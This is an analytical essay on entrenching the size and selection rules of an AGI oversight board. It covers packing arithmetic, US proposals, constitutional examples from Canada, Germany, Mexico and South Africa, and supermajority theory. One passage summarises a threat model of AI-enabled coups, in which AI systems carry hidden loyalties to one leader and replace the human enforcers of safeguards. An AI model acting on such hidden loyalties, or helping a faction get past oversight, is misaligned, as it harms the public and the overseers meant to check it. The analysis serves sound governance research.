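# Design options for locking in the size and selection rules of an AGI oversight board

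## What an AGI oversight board is and how packing one works

An AGI oversight board is a body with legal power to approve, refuse or halt key steps in a frontier AI project, especially one run by a state. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people can do. A government that builds such a system, or takes over a company that is building one, concentrates a great deal of power, and a board with a veto is one proposed check on that power. How well the check works depends on who sits on the board. Even if the law protects every member from dismissal, anyone who can add seats or rewrite the rules for filling them can pack the board with a friendly majority.

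A board's composition rules set how many seats it has, who appoints members, who qualifies, and how long members serve. Board packing means changing the number of seats or the selection rules to change who holds the majority. Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary law or decision. The general question is how far entrenching the composition rules can prevent packing, and what other effects it has.

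### What the board would decide

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) offers the most concrete US design. It assumes that the US government has brought AGI development into a single project under its own control. Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts with binding authority over training a large model at a new compute threshold (a step up in the computing power used for training) and over using a trained model inside the project for listed kinds of research. Members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors.

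The board would vote on each model several times. The first vote would come before pre-training, the long phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and the second before post-training, which tunes the model for particular tasks and adds safety features. The board would vote again before staff use the model internally, and whenever the project wants to give it more systems, data or computing power. Each time, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe in a stated setting. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed, meaning a set share above one half, such as two thirds.

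A simple majority would be enough for reversible matters, such as changes to reporting requirements. The board would have no say over how to use AI for strategic purposes or whether to negotiate with a rival state, although Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that the line is blurred, since worry about a competitor can change how much risk a member will tolerate. The board would still control the pace of the project, so a government in a race would have an obvious reason to want a board that says yes.

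The proposal uses the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the independent agency that oversees US nuclear weapons facilities, as a model for appointments. The President appoints up to five members with the Senate's consent, and at most three may belong to one party. Under the founding statute, members must be respected experts in nuclear safety. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the President choose. The agency can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy must answer but need not follow. Hastings-Woodhouse finds a closer analogy for binding power in the five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who set mandatory policy on reactor safety.

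The expertise requirement transfers badly to AI risk, which, unlike nuclear safety, is not an established profession. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts of catastrophic risk. A statute that required only "AI expertise" would make a very wide range of candidates eligible, including allies of someone trying to pack the board.

The party cap gives more protection. On a five-seat board with a cap of three seats per party and a two-thirds rule, the larger party always needs at least one outside vote, because three of five is less than two thirds. But if Congress adds a sixth seat and raises the cap to four, the same party can hold four of the six votes, which is exactly two thirds. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't specify the size of the supermajority or a rule for changing the number of seats, and puts the danger of concentrated power outside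 the proposal's scope.

### What exists in December 2026

The United States has no such board. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, using his administration's preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force and leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief Emil Michael and the federal personnel director Scott Kupor. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), it has no statutory authority, budget or place in government, and it answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force adopted a charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work, and commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's council of science advisers.

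In December the Force and six companies agreed on dates for the companies to hire outside auditors and set internal controls. The pledges are voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Each company also aims to have an independent committee of its own board review compliance by 31 January 2027. These committees are the closest the arrangement comes to an oversight board. Nobody would need to pack the Force, because the President named its leaders in a social media post and could name more the same way.

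A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026 would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a cabinet-level AI department. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts would give the department independent scientific advice. The summary doesn't set the board's size or say how members would be appointed. That omission matters less because the department would give final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), so someone trying to control that decision would target the department rather than the board.

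Other efforts are even further from a board with a veto. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft with that power, but two weeks later *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported deadlock. A bipartisan House bill would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, which exists only because a Commerce Secretary created it (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a commission of committee leaders, former officials, company and public-interest representatives, and independent experts that would report within six months and advise Congress on what to build.

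### The arithmetic of packing

Suppose a board has n members and k of them oppose the packer. The packer adds m seats and fills every one with a loyal vote. The packer's side then has n − k + m votes on a board of n + m. A simple majority requires

n − k + m > (n + m)/2, which reduces to m > 2k − n.

A two-thirds majority requires

n − k + m ≥ 2(n + m)/3, which reduces to m ≥ 3k − n.

Suppose five members of a seven-member board oppose the packer. Here 2k − n is 3, so the packer needs four new seats for a majority, giving it six votes of eleven. If decisions require two thirds, it needs eight new seats, for ten votes of fifteen. The higher threshold doubles the number of new seats needed, but this protects the board less than it seems to, because a legislature that can pass a bill adding four seats can usually pass one adding eight, and what deters it from the larger bill is mostly the added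 embarrassment.

Packing also works by shrinking the board. If the packer abolishes r seats held by opponents, the packer has n − k votes on a board of n − r, and a simple majority again requires r > 2k − n. On a board of two loyalists and five opponents, abolishing four opponents' seats leaves the packer with two of three votes, which is both a simple majority and two thirds. The packer can do this without naming anyone, since a lower retirement age or a narrower definition of "expert" may remove the opponents. One obstacle is the quorum, the smallest number of members who must take part for a board to act. Three members can't approve anything under a quorum of four, so a packer who wants approvals must also lower the quorum.

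Changing who appoints members can pack a board without changing the number of seats. Suppose the statute lets the President choose only from a scientific academy's list, and an amendment removes that requirement. The membership doesn't change immediately, but the President can now replace each departing opponent with a loyalist, so one side loses a vote and the other gains it. After s of the k opponents are replaced, the packer has n − k + s of the n votes, which is a majority when s > k − n/2 and two thirds when s ≥ k − n/3. On the seven-seat board, a majority takes two replacements and two thirds takes three.

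| Method, seven seats with five opponents | Changes needed for a simple majority | Changes needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Add loyal seats | 4 (6 votes of 11) | 8 (10 votes of 15) |
| Abolish opponents' seats | 4 (2 votes of 3) | 4 (2 votes of 3) |
| Replace opponents as they leave | 2 (4 votes of 7) | 3 (5 votes of 7) |

Packing a board by replacing its members requires filling only a few seats, but it takes years. Staggered terms make it slower because they end in different years, so no single appointer can replace the whole board at once. If one term ends each year, the packer waits at least two years for a majority, and four if the two friendly members' terms end first.

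These sums assume that everyone votes and every appointee stays loyal. Appointees sometimes vote against the wishes of the people who chose them, so a careful packer would appoint more members than the sums require.

The number of seats a packer needs depends on the size of the supermajority and on whether it is required to approve the project or to halt it. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the project cannot proceed until a supermajority approves it, so under a two-thirds rule a packer who wants to press ahead needs all eight new seats. If the project instead proceeds unless two thirds vote to halt it, the packer needs only one new seat, because five of seven is more than two thirds and five of eight is less. Even under the stricter default, four new seats would give the packer a simple majority, which could change the reporting requirements and approve the evaluation techniques, and so reduce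 the evidence that the remaining opponents rely on.

### Why an ordinary statute is no lock

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes establishing the board through an act of Congress. A President could not add seats to a statutory board by order, but the next majority in Congress could amend the act like any other.

The US Supreme Court is an example of this. The Constitution protects the justices' tenure but lets Congress set their number, and the Judiciary Act of 1789 provided six seats. An act of 1801 would have cut the court to five at the next vacancy, but a new majority in Congress repealed it in 1802, before any vacancy arose. Congress raised the number to seven in 1807, nine in 1837 and ten in 1863. In 1866 it ordered the court to shrink to seven as justices left, and President Andrew Johnson, then in open conflict with Congress, never filled a seat. In 1869, after Johnson left office, Congress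 set the number at nine.

Some of these changes had ordinary reasons: the increases of 1807, 1837 and 1863 came with new judicial circuits for a growing country. A rule that blocked packing would have blocked those increases too. The number has stayed at nine since 1869 because of habit and the political backlash a change would bring. The statute is no harder to amend than it was in Johnson's day. A new AI board would have the same weak legal protection, without a long-standing habit of leaving its size alone.

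The founding act might provide that no later law may change the number of seats unless two thirds of each house agree. The orthodox view in both American and British law is that such a clause fails, because one legislature cannot bind its successors. Each has the same lawmaking power as the one before, so an ordinary majority can repeal the two-thirds clause and then add seats, or do both in one bill. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted this principle for general legislation in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), but held that Georgia could not take back land it had already sold. That exception protects rights acquired under a contract, so board members, who hold a public office, can expect little help from it.

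The doctrine's democratic purpose is to stop those who win power today from governing future voters. The same worry applies to an AGI board, because any lock strong enough to keep out a packer also protects the founding faction, the party or group that appoints most of the first members. A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it, limits that advantage but also lets a packer wait for the lock to expire.

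### Four possible attackers

How well a lock works depends on who is trying to break it. An executive acting alone can choose among candidates, leave seats empty and issue orders, which is enough to pack a body like the Super Intelligence Force. To pack a statutory board, the same executive needs help from the legislature or has to break the law.

A simple legislative majority can rewrite any ordinary statute, though in the United States it also needs the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. The most obvious danger there is therefore one party controlling both Congress and the White House. Defences against such a party have to be in law that ranks above ordinary statutes. The constitution might require a supermajority to change the board, or multi-chamber consent, in which several separately chosen bodies must each agree.

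A party large enough to amend the constitution can also remove those defences. One party would find it very hard to reach the threshold in the US, where an amendment needs the approval of three quarters of the states. But where two thirds of a single chamber can amend the constitution, one election may be enough. Designers have other tools for this case. Treaty anchoring places the composition rules in an international agreement that one state cannot amend alone. An external guarantor is a court, official or foreign body, outside the board and its creators, that can enforce the rules. An own-consent rule requires the board's consent for any change to its composition.

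The people who control the AI pose a different kind of threat, because they may not need to change the rules. The research organisation Forethought makes this case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators have depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse an order, but sufficiently advanced AI would let a leader replace those people with systems loyal to one person. Project leaders could also build in loyalties that nobody else detects, or keep the strongest capabilities for themselves, including skill at finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. A court ruling that a packed board is unlawful would have little effect if AI had replaced the people who would enforce it.

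Forethought's argument concerns future systems and has no completed example behind it. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power, but argues that one person could not remove them all unilaterally and that some leaders would not try without a clear opening. In a state-run project, the head of the executive may also command the AI, which would combine the attacker with the weakest legal position and the one with the most power in practice. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless other risks require one, and to have the safeguards working before AI systems can substantially help with a coup.

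## Writing the board's size and appointment rules into a constitution

If a constitution fixes the number of seats on an AGI oversight board, adding seats requires a constitutional amendment, which usually takes a supermajority, the agreement of several bodies, or both. A simple majority can still change any rules that the drafters leave to ordinary law.

### What the clause has to fix

The constitution must give an exact number of members, because "at least seven" lets a legislature add seats and "up to seven" lets it remove them. If the board works in panels, the clause should also fix the number of panels. Otherwise a majority could create a new panel, fill it with allies and send it the important decisions. The clause also needs to fix the board's voting threshold. Suppose a group trying to pack the board already controls four of seven votes, and approvals require two thirds. The group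 could add two loyal members, giving it six votes of nine, or lower the threshold to a simple majority without adding anyone.

The clause also has to name the appointing bodies. *The paradox of judicial reforms in Latin America* (Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán, 2026) distinguishes procedures in which two or more bodies must agree on each member from procedures that give each body its own quota of seats. Agreement tends to produce mainstream appointees. Quotas draw on a wider pool and stop one captured body from filling every seat, but they also let each body appoint a partisan whom nobody else has vetted. Where a legislature appoints members, the majority required to elect one is also part of the rule, and drafters can easily leave it out.

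The definition of an AI expert also needs protection, since someone trying to pack the board can loosen it to admit allies or tighten it to remove sitting members. Applying new definitions only to future appointees protects sitting members but still lets allies in. A detailed definition in the constitution would prevent both, but it could soon become outdated because the relevant skills change within a few years. Drafters could instead name the scientific bodies that certify candidates, although someone trying to pack the board might then try to capture those bodies.

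The constitution needs to set the length of members' terms, a retirement age and a rule on reappointment, or an ordinary law could create vacancies by changing them. It also needs a quorum that is neither too low nor too high. A low quorum lets a small group of members decide for the whole board. A quorum of six on a seven-seat board lets two loyal members stop all business by staying away, and if the project may proceed unless the board objects, their absence allows it to proceed.

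An appointer can also leave seats empty. Mexico's constitution gave its competition commission seven seats, but in 2022 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador had left three empty, so the commission was one member short for decisions that required five votes. The Supreme Court ordered him to make nominations that November. Drafters can guard against this by letting outgoing members stay until their successors arrive, but this favours anyone who likes the current members and can block replacements. They can also let another body appoint after a deadline, but this favours whoever controls that body and can wait for a deadlock.

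### Canada: one sentence that froze a statute

Canada's constitution protects the composition of its Supreme Court but does not specify it. The Supreme Court Act, an ordinary federal statute, provides for nine judges and reserves three seats for Quebec. The Constitution Act, 1982 requires the consent of Parliament and all ten provincial legislatures for a change to "the composition of the Supreme Court of Canada". For three decades it was unclear whether those words protected the statute, and when the question reached court, the federal government argued that they did not.

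A disputed appointment to the Supreme Court of Canada settled the question. On 3 October 2013 the federal cabinet named Marc Nadon to a Quebec seat. Nadon sat on the Federal Court of Appeal and was not practising in Quebec as a lawyer or judge (Snyder 2014, *Reference re Supreme Court Act*). A legal challenge was filed on the afternoon of 7 October, the day he was sworn in, and he stepped aside the next day. The government asked the Supreme Court to rule on his eligibility and added a clause to a budget bill declaring that former Quebec advocates qualified.

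On 21 March 2014, six of the seven judges who heard the case ruled against the government. According to the docket for the Supreme Court of Canada's *In the Matter of Section 53 of the Supreme Court Act* (2014), Nadon's appointment was void from the start. The Court's judgment, *Reference Re Supreme Court Act* (2014), also held that any substantive change to who may hold the Quebec seats is a change to the Court's composition and needs unanimous consent, even if the change is called a clarification. The judges treated the size of the Court the same way. Parliament could pass the matching clause for the other six seats on its own because that clause only restated existing law.

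Drafters could copy Canada's approach for an AGI board by leaving the details in a statute and adding one constitutional sentence that requires a special procedure to change the board's composition. Legislators could agree on that sentence more easily than on a full list of rules. However, it would be unclear which details count as composition, a question that took 32 years to answer in Canada.

The constitutional rule held against a government that was prepared to obey a court. Stephen Harper, the prime minister who chose Nadon, had appointed four of the seven judges, but three of those four voted against the appointment, so having appointed them did not guarantee him their support. The case still took 165 days from challenge to ruling. In that time, an invalidly appointed member of an AGI board could vote on several models unless, like Nadon, the member stood aside. Requiring members to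 stand aside whenever someone sued would let any litigant remove a vote.

### Germany: sixteen seats in the constitution, the election rule outside it

Until December 2024, Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, fixed very little about the Federal Constitutional Court. It had the Bundestag (the elected chamber) and the Bundesrat (which represents the state governments) each choose half the judges, but ordinary law set the number of judges and their terms. A simple majority could therefore have created a third senate, as the Court's panels are called, and filled it.

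On 24 September 2024 the Social Democrats, the Christian Democrats, the Greens and the Free Democrats introduced an amendment to Germany's Basic Law. The explanatory notes to the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)* (2024) cite attacks on constitutional courts in other European countries. The new Article 93 fixes the Federal Constitutional Court at two senates of eight judges, and the Bundestag and Bundesrat each elect half of each senate. Judges serve 12 years or until the age of 68, can't be re-elected, and stay in office until a successor arrives. The Court had no objection, according to a press release from the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2024). The Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)* (2024) records that chamber's consent on 20 December, one day after the Bundestag's vote.

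The sponsors left in ordinary law the important rule that a judge needs two thirds of the votes in the electing chamber. They added a fallback that allows an ordinary law to let the other chamber fill a seat if the first misses a deadline. The parties had disagreed about entrenching the two-thirds rule. In an expert statement to the Bundestag, Schneider reports that the Court took no position because the dispute depended on forecasts of future majorities.

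Putting the two-thirds rule for electing judges in the Basic Law would let a party with just over a third of the Bundestag block every election there, and the others could not relax the rule without its votes. Leaving the rule in ordinary law lets a simple majority change it to break such a blockade, but the same majority could also change it to elect loyalists. The Bundestag fills four of the eight seats in each senate of the Constitutional Court, so its majority could fill half of a senate with loyalists as terms ran out. That would be enough to protect a government's laws, because a tied senate cannot find a breach of the Basic Law. Half the seats on an AGI board would likewise be enough for whichever side wins ties.

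The Basic Law does not set the quorum either. The current statute requires six of a senate's eight judges to take part, and a simple majority could amend it to require all eight, so that a single absence would stop the senate's work.

The first dispute over judicial elections under the new article came within months. After the February 2025 election, the far-right AfD and the Left Party together held 216 of 630 Bundestag seats, more than a third. The governing Christian and Social Democrats had 328 and the Greens 85, which together left them seven votes short of two thirds if every member voted. The Bundestag was due to elect three judges on 11 July, but party leaders took the vote off the agenda that day because too many Christian Democrats refused to support Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, a law professor nominated by their coalition partner, largely over her views on abortion law. She withdrew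 in August, and on 25 September the Bundestag elected the Social Democrats' new nominee, Sigrid Emmenegger, along with Ann-Katrin Kaufhold and Günter Spinner.

Outgoing judges stayed in office until their successors took over, so the delay left no empty seats, and the Bundesrat never used its fallback power. Nobody tried to change the number of seats, so the episode tested the election and continuity rules far more than the new lock. The two-thirds rule survived even though the coalition had enough votes to repeal it. A revolt inside the government stopped the July vote, and a fallback chamber is little help against that if the same parties are also quarrelling there.

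### Mexico: when one coalition can amend

Amending the Mexican constitution requires the votes of two thirds of the members present in each federal chamber and the approval of a majority of the 32 state legislatures. In June 2024 the coalition led by the Morena party won about 55 per cent of the vote for the lower house and, under the seat allocation rules, about 73 per cent of the seats. In the Senate it fell three seats short of two thirds. Two opposition senators then joined the coalition, and a third provided the last vote needed when the Senate passed a constitutional reform of the judiciary by 86 votes to 41 on 11 September. Enough state legislatures approved the reform within days, and it took effect that month, weeks after the new Congress first met.

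Mexico's constitutional amendment cut the Supreme Court from 11 seats to nine and the justices' terms from 15 years to 12. The requirement to choose every justice again mattered more than the smaller number of seats. Nearly all federal and state judges were replaced through popular elections, according to a panel of scholars in Judicature's *Mexico's Judicial Elections* (2026). Latinoamérica21's *Who Controls Power* argues that the ruling party selects the candidates and voters merely ratify them. A legal challenge reached the old Supreme Court in November 2024 and failed by one vote.

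A further amendment, in December 2024, abolished several autonomous agencies, including the competition commission and the telecommunications regulator. These resemble an AGI board more closely than a court does. Each had seven commissioners with staggered nine-year terms. Candidates sat an examination set by an independent committee, the President chose from its shortlist, and the Senate confirmed the choice by a two-thirds vote. The constitution contained nearly everything a careful drafter would want, but a coalition with enough votes to amend it removed the agencies. A clause that fixes a board's seats should therefore also fix its existence and powers, though this helps only while no single coalition can meet the amendment threshold.

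### What the statistics can tell a designer

Researchers disagree about whether strict amendment rules reduce amendments. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* lists six studies that find they do and four that find no effect. The best-known null result is Ginsburg and Melton's *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), which compared formal rules with "amendment culture", measured as the rate of amendment under a country's previous constitution. Across 790 past and present constitutions, culture predicted amendment, while the formal rules mostly did not. Higher voting thresholds were even associated with slightly more amendments.

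Tsebelis (2025), in *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments*, objects that most democracies in his sample kept the same amendment rules when they replaced their constitutions, so similar amendment rates before and after may reflect the unchanged rules rather than culture. He also argues that including the past rate in a regression hides the effect of everything else that persists over time. He simulated data in which the rules had a real effect, and the regression still attributed nearly everything to the past rate.

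His own test, in *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, covers 103 democracies and an index that combines the number of bodies that must agree with the majorities they need. His fitted line for all amendments is

amendment rate = 0.519 − 0.298 × rigidity,

where the rate is the share of democratic years with at least one amendment. A country near the flexible end of the index, at 0.5, would amend in about 37 years of every hundred, and a country at 1.5 in about seven. Flexible countries also vary more in how often they make important amendments. Tsebelis concludes that rigid rules keep amendments rare while flexible rules only permit them. If that is right, a lock does restrain a packer, and a long quiet period under a weak rule is poor evidence that the rule is safe.

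Neither side measured packing. Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán came closer by studying 3,994 justices on Latin American high courts between 1900 and 2021. They estimated each justice's chance of leaving in a given year, allowing for coups, new governments, length of service and who had appointed the justice. The chance was about 0.15 in a year without constitutional reform, 0.28 in a year with a reform that weakened the court, and 0.21 in a year with a reform that strengthened it. When a reform weakened three features of the court at once, such as tenure and appointments, the chance was 0.43.

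Reforms that strengthen a court raise turnover among its judges partly because politicians use them to bring in new judges. The Dominican constitution of 1963 protected judges' tenure, but only after the National Assembly had purged the sitting judges. Of the 54 strengthening reforms in the data, 19 also included a provision that weakened the court.

The most relevant finding for a board is that justices were more likely to leave courts whose size the constitution fixes, with a coefficient of 0.31. If the model is logistic, as the published probabilities suggest, their odds of leaving were about 37 per cent higher, enough to raise a yearly risk of 15 per cent to about 19 per cent. Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán attribute this to politicians forcing judges out when they can't add seats. If they are right, a board whose size is locked would also need strong protection against the dismissal of its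 members.

The data don't establish that reading. Countries did not fix the size of their courts at random, and some may have done so because they were already fighting over judges, which would raise turnover regardless of the clause. Rigid rules can also look more effective than they are, since stable countries may be more willing to adopt them. Pérez-Liñán and Castagnola (2014), in *Judicial Instability and Endogenous Constitutional Change*, used a two-stage model to account for hidden causes of both constitutional change and turnover, and still found that the change itself destabilised courts. But their model addresses the decision to change a constitution, not why some countries fix the number of seats. The newer study's count of reforms also omits ordinary statutes, which is how Argentina changed its number of justices. The study therefore can't settle whether fixed-size courts suffer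 less political capture overall because the packing they prevent outweighs the extra purges.

As a rough guide, at the Latin American rates about one seat a year would open on a seven-member board in normal times, and about two in the year of a hostile reform. Replacing two opponents would give a simple majority to someone trying to pack the board who already had two allies on it. Turnover on an expert board might differ a good deal from turnover on a court, since board members could leave for well-paid jobs in the industry they oversee.

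### Could an amendment pass before the board is needed?

Britain could act fastest but would gain least, because it has no constitutional law that ranks above an act of Parliament. An ordinary majority could create a board one month and enlarge it the next. In October 2019 the government failed to win the two-thirds vote that the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 required for an early election. Parliament then took three days to pass a short act setting a date, which needed only a simple majority. The UK Supreme Court's statute lets ministers increase the number of judges without a new act, by an order that both houses approve.

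Germany can amend its constitution quickly when enough legislators support the change. The court amendment took 87 days. In March 2025 the outgoing Bundestag changed the Basic Law's borrowing limits in under two weeks, because the parties in favour were about to lose their two-thirds majority. The court amendment also passed before they lost it. An amendment needs the votes of two thirds of all Bundestag members, whether or not they vote. The parties that backed the court amendment and still hold seats would now need support from the AfD or the Left to reach that threshold, and so would the sponsors of an AGI board. A brief supermajority can also help a lock last, because later majorities may lack the votes to remove it.

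In the United States, a constitutional amendment proposed by Congress needs two thirds of each house and then 38 of the 50 states, so 13 states can block it. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend* notes that studies of amendment difficulty agree the US Constitution is hard to amend. The fastest ratification took 100 days in 1971, for the amendment that lowered the voting age to 18. The two-term limit on presidents, a closer parallel because it restrained the executive, took almost four years. Congress has sent two amendments to the states since 1971, and neither won 38 states by its deadline. An amendment on AI oversight might move faster after a serious accident, but an AGI project could train several generations of models while the states deliberated. The amendment would also need a separate provision to stop the President from dismissing the board's members.

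A US board would therefore have to start under an ordinary statute, and it could be packed until an amendment was ratified. The sponsors could propose the statute and the amendment together. They would need to check the amendment's transitional provisions, because ending the first members' terms on ratification, as the Dominican clause allowed for judges, would let whoever controlled appointments at the time fill every seat. Keeping those members would avoid the purge but prolong the influence of the faction that chose them.

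## Requiring supermajorities or several chambers to change the board

A constitutional lock on an AGI board is only as strong as the vote needed to amend the constitution. A high threshold helps because anyone trying to pack the board needs more people to agree, and some of them will have reasons to refuse. How much it helps depends on how many of those people decide independently. If one party leader controls 70 per cent of a chamber, a two-thirds vote there requires only that leader's support.

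### How often a large enough coalition appears

Suppose that in any given year there is a probability p that a coalition able to meet the threshold appears and wants to pack the board. The chance that none appears in T years is (1 − p)^T, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^T.

| Chance in one year | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 83% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 64% |
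| 0.01 | 5% | 18% |

These values of p are illustrative, since nobody has estimated p for an AI board. A simple majority might belong in the top row and a demanding supermajority in one of the others. Keeping the 20-year risk under 10 per cent would require a p of about 0.005, which means one such coalition every two centuries on average. The five-year column may matter more if the project trains its most dangerous models within a few years of the board's creation.

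How much a second chamber helps depends on how likely the same coalition is to control both. Suppose a hostile coalition has a 0.05 chance each year of controlling each of two chambers. If the two chances are independent, it controls both with a probability of 0.0025 a year, or about 5 per cent over 20 years. But the chances are rarely independent. If p is the yearly probability that the coalition controls the first chamber, and q is the probability that it then also controls the second, the yearly risk is p × q. If a single landslide captures both chambers, q is 1 and the 20-year risk is 64 per cent, the same as with one chamber. Even with q at 0.8, the risk is 56 per cent.

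Chambers that the same voters elect on the same day, from the same party lists, will have a q close to 1, as Mexico's 2024 election showed. Designers can lower q by having the second body chosen by different voters or at a different time. US voters elect only about a third of the Senate every two years, and separate state elections decide who controls the German Bundesrat.

The formula treats years as independent, although a winning coalition usually lasts for several years. If hostile years come in long runs, the chance of at least one within 20 years is lower than the table shows, but a packer who wins has more time to act. The formula also treats p as fixed, even though a packer who is a few votes short can try to raise it by winning over opponents or changing who votes.

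### The cost of a high threshold

Designers could require unanimity to change the board, but this would make correcting mistakes in its design very difficult, as well as packing it. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they consider which voting rule a person would choose for a group before knowing how particular votes will turn out.

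A person choosing a voting rule faces two expected costs. The cost of being outvoted falls as the share of the group that must agree rises, and reaches zero at unanimity, when everyone has a veto. The cost of reaching agreement rises with that share, steeply near unanimity, because each remaining holdout can demand concessions. The best rule minimises the sum of the two. Buchanan and Tullock argue in *The Rule of Unanimity* that someone who ignored the cost of bargaining would always choose unanimity, and in *The Costs of Decision-Making* they treat that cost as the only rational economic reason for accepting anything less.

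A simple pair of curves illustrates the balance. Let s be the share who must agree, A(1 − s)² the cost of being outvoted and Bs² the cost of reaching agreement. The sum is smallest at

s = A/(A + B).

The best voting threshold depends on the harm from passing a bad change (A) and the harm from blocking a good one (B). It is one half if A equals B, two thirds if A is twice B, and nine tenths if A is nine times B. For changes to a board's composition, A is large because losing control of the board affects every later vote on every model. B is fairly small if honest reasons to change the number of seats arise only once in a decade or so. The same reasoning supports a lower threshold for the board's routine business, which comes up constantly.

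Buchanan and Tullock's account leaves out the harm done when a minority blocks a change that most people need. In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae counted both kinds of harm and conjectured that simple majority rule does best overall, and other scholars later proved it. That result depends on weighting the two harms equally. They may be very unequal for an AGI board, because supporters of a rejected expansion can propose it again next year, while a packed board could approve something that nobody can undo.

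### Rules that survive a vote on themselves

A high voting threshold offers little protection if the people it restrains can vote to lower it. Barbera and Jackson's *Choosing How to Choose* (2004) examines when they would. Suppose a group needs s votes to pass any change, including a change to s itself. The rule is self-stable if there is no other rule that s or more members prefer, since that many members could vote to adopt it.

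In the model, members choose a rule before they know which proposals will come up, but each knows how likely he or she is to favour change. In one example with ten members, four are cautious, with a 1 per cent chance of supporting any given change, and six are reformers, with a 99 per cent chance. The reformers most want a threshold of four votes, because any four supporters are probably four of the six reformers. The cautious members most want eight, because eight supporters must include at least half of the cautious group.

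Under simple majority rule, which takes six votes, the six reformers can lower the threshold to four. The four cautious members then have enough votes to raise it again. At a threshold of seven or eight, the reformers don't have enough votes to lower it, and the cautious members don't have enough to raise it from seven to eight. Seven and eight are therefore the only self-stable rules in this group. Barbera and Jackson also construct a group of five with no self-stable rule. Three members can lower the threshold from three to two, and the other two can then raise it back to three.

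Barbera and Jackson call it "dangerously simplistic" to use one rule both for ordinary business and for changing the rules. Their main result is that a stable arrangement always exists if a group may use a different rule for each. Requiring a simple majority for ordinary business and unanimity to change that rule is stable in every group. The more familiar arrangement, which requires two thirds to change the rule instead of unanimity, can fail. In a group of 16, for example, 11 reformers would have just over two thirds of the votes and would use them to make ordinary business easier to pass. The two-thirds arrangement is stable if at least a third of the members oppose raising the ordinary threshold and at least a third oppose lowering it.

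A two-thirds rule for changing an AGI board's composition must also apply to changes to the rule itself, or a simple majority could repeal it. In California, local school bonds needed two thirds of the vote, but a statewide ballot measure could lower that threshold with a simple majority. In 2000 voters lowered it to 55 per cent with 53.4 per cent of the vote, a share that would not have met even the new threshold.

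Writing a supermajority requirement into the rules may not be enough to protect it. Barbera and Jackson describe the US Senate as needing 60 votes to end a debate and 67 to change its rules. In 2013 and 2017, after their paper appeared, simple majorities voted to reinterpret those rules, ending the 60-vote requirement for nominations.

Barbera and Jackson assume a fixed set of voters. Someone who can add voters doesn't need to persuade any of the existing ones.

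### South Africa: enlarging the chamber that had to consent

The South Africa Act 1909, a British statute that served as the country's constitution, protected the right of Coloured people (the official term for people of mixed descent) in the Cape Province to vote on the same roll as white voters. Parliament could remove that right only if two thirds of the members of both houses, sitting together, voted to do so. Changing the clause that set this requirement took the same two-thirds vote.

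In 1951 the National Party government passed an act that put these voters on a separate roll. The government passed it by simple majorities in each house, sitting separately, and argued that no earlier law could bind a sovereign Parliament. On 20 March 1952 all five judges of the Appellate Division, the country's highest court, held the act invalid. In *Harris v Minister of the Interior* (1952) they distinguished between what Parliament may enact and how its members must enact it. Parliament could abolish the right, but for that purpose "Parliament" meant the two houses sitting together and voting by a two-thirds majority.

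The government then tried to get around the judges with a second act, which turned Parliament into a "High Court of Parliament" that could overrule them on such questions. The Appellate Division struck this down in November 1952 because the new court was simply Parliament under another name. The National Party increased its majority in the 1953 election and called a joint sitting, but the bill fell 16 votes short that September, according to the newspaper report *Cape Voting Bill*.

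In 1955 a new prime minister, J. G. Strijdom, changed the membership of the Senate and the Appellate Division. The special procedure did not cover the size of either body, as liberalism.co.za's *Constitutional Crisis (1951-1955)* points out, so simple majorities could change it. One act raised the number of judges hearing constitutional cases from five to eleven. Another enlarged the Senate from 48 seats to 89 and replaced proportional election of the provincial senators with majority voting, which let the leading party in each province take all of that province's seats. *Upper House in Africa* (The Press, 1955) gives figures showing the effect on a joint sitting, in which the lower house had 159 members.

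| Joint sitting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 207 | 248 |
| Votes needed for two thirds | 138 | 166 |
| Government members of the lower house | 94 | 94 |
| Government senators | 30 | 77 |
| Government votes in total | 124 | 171 |

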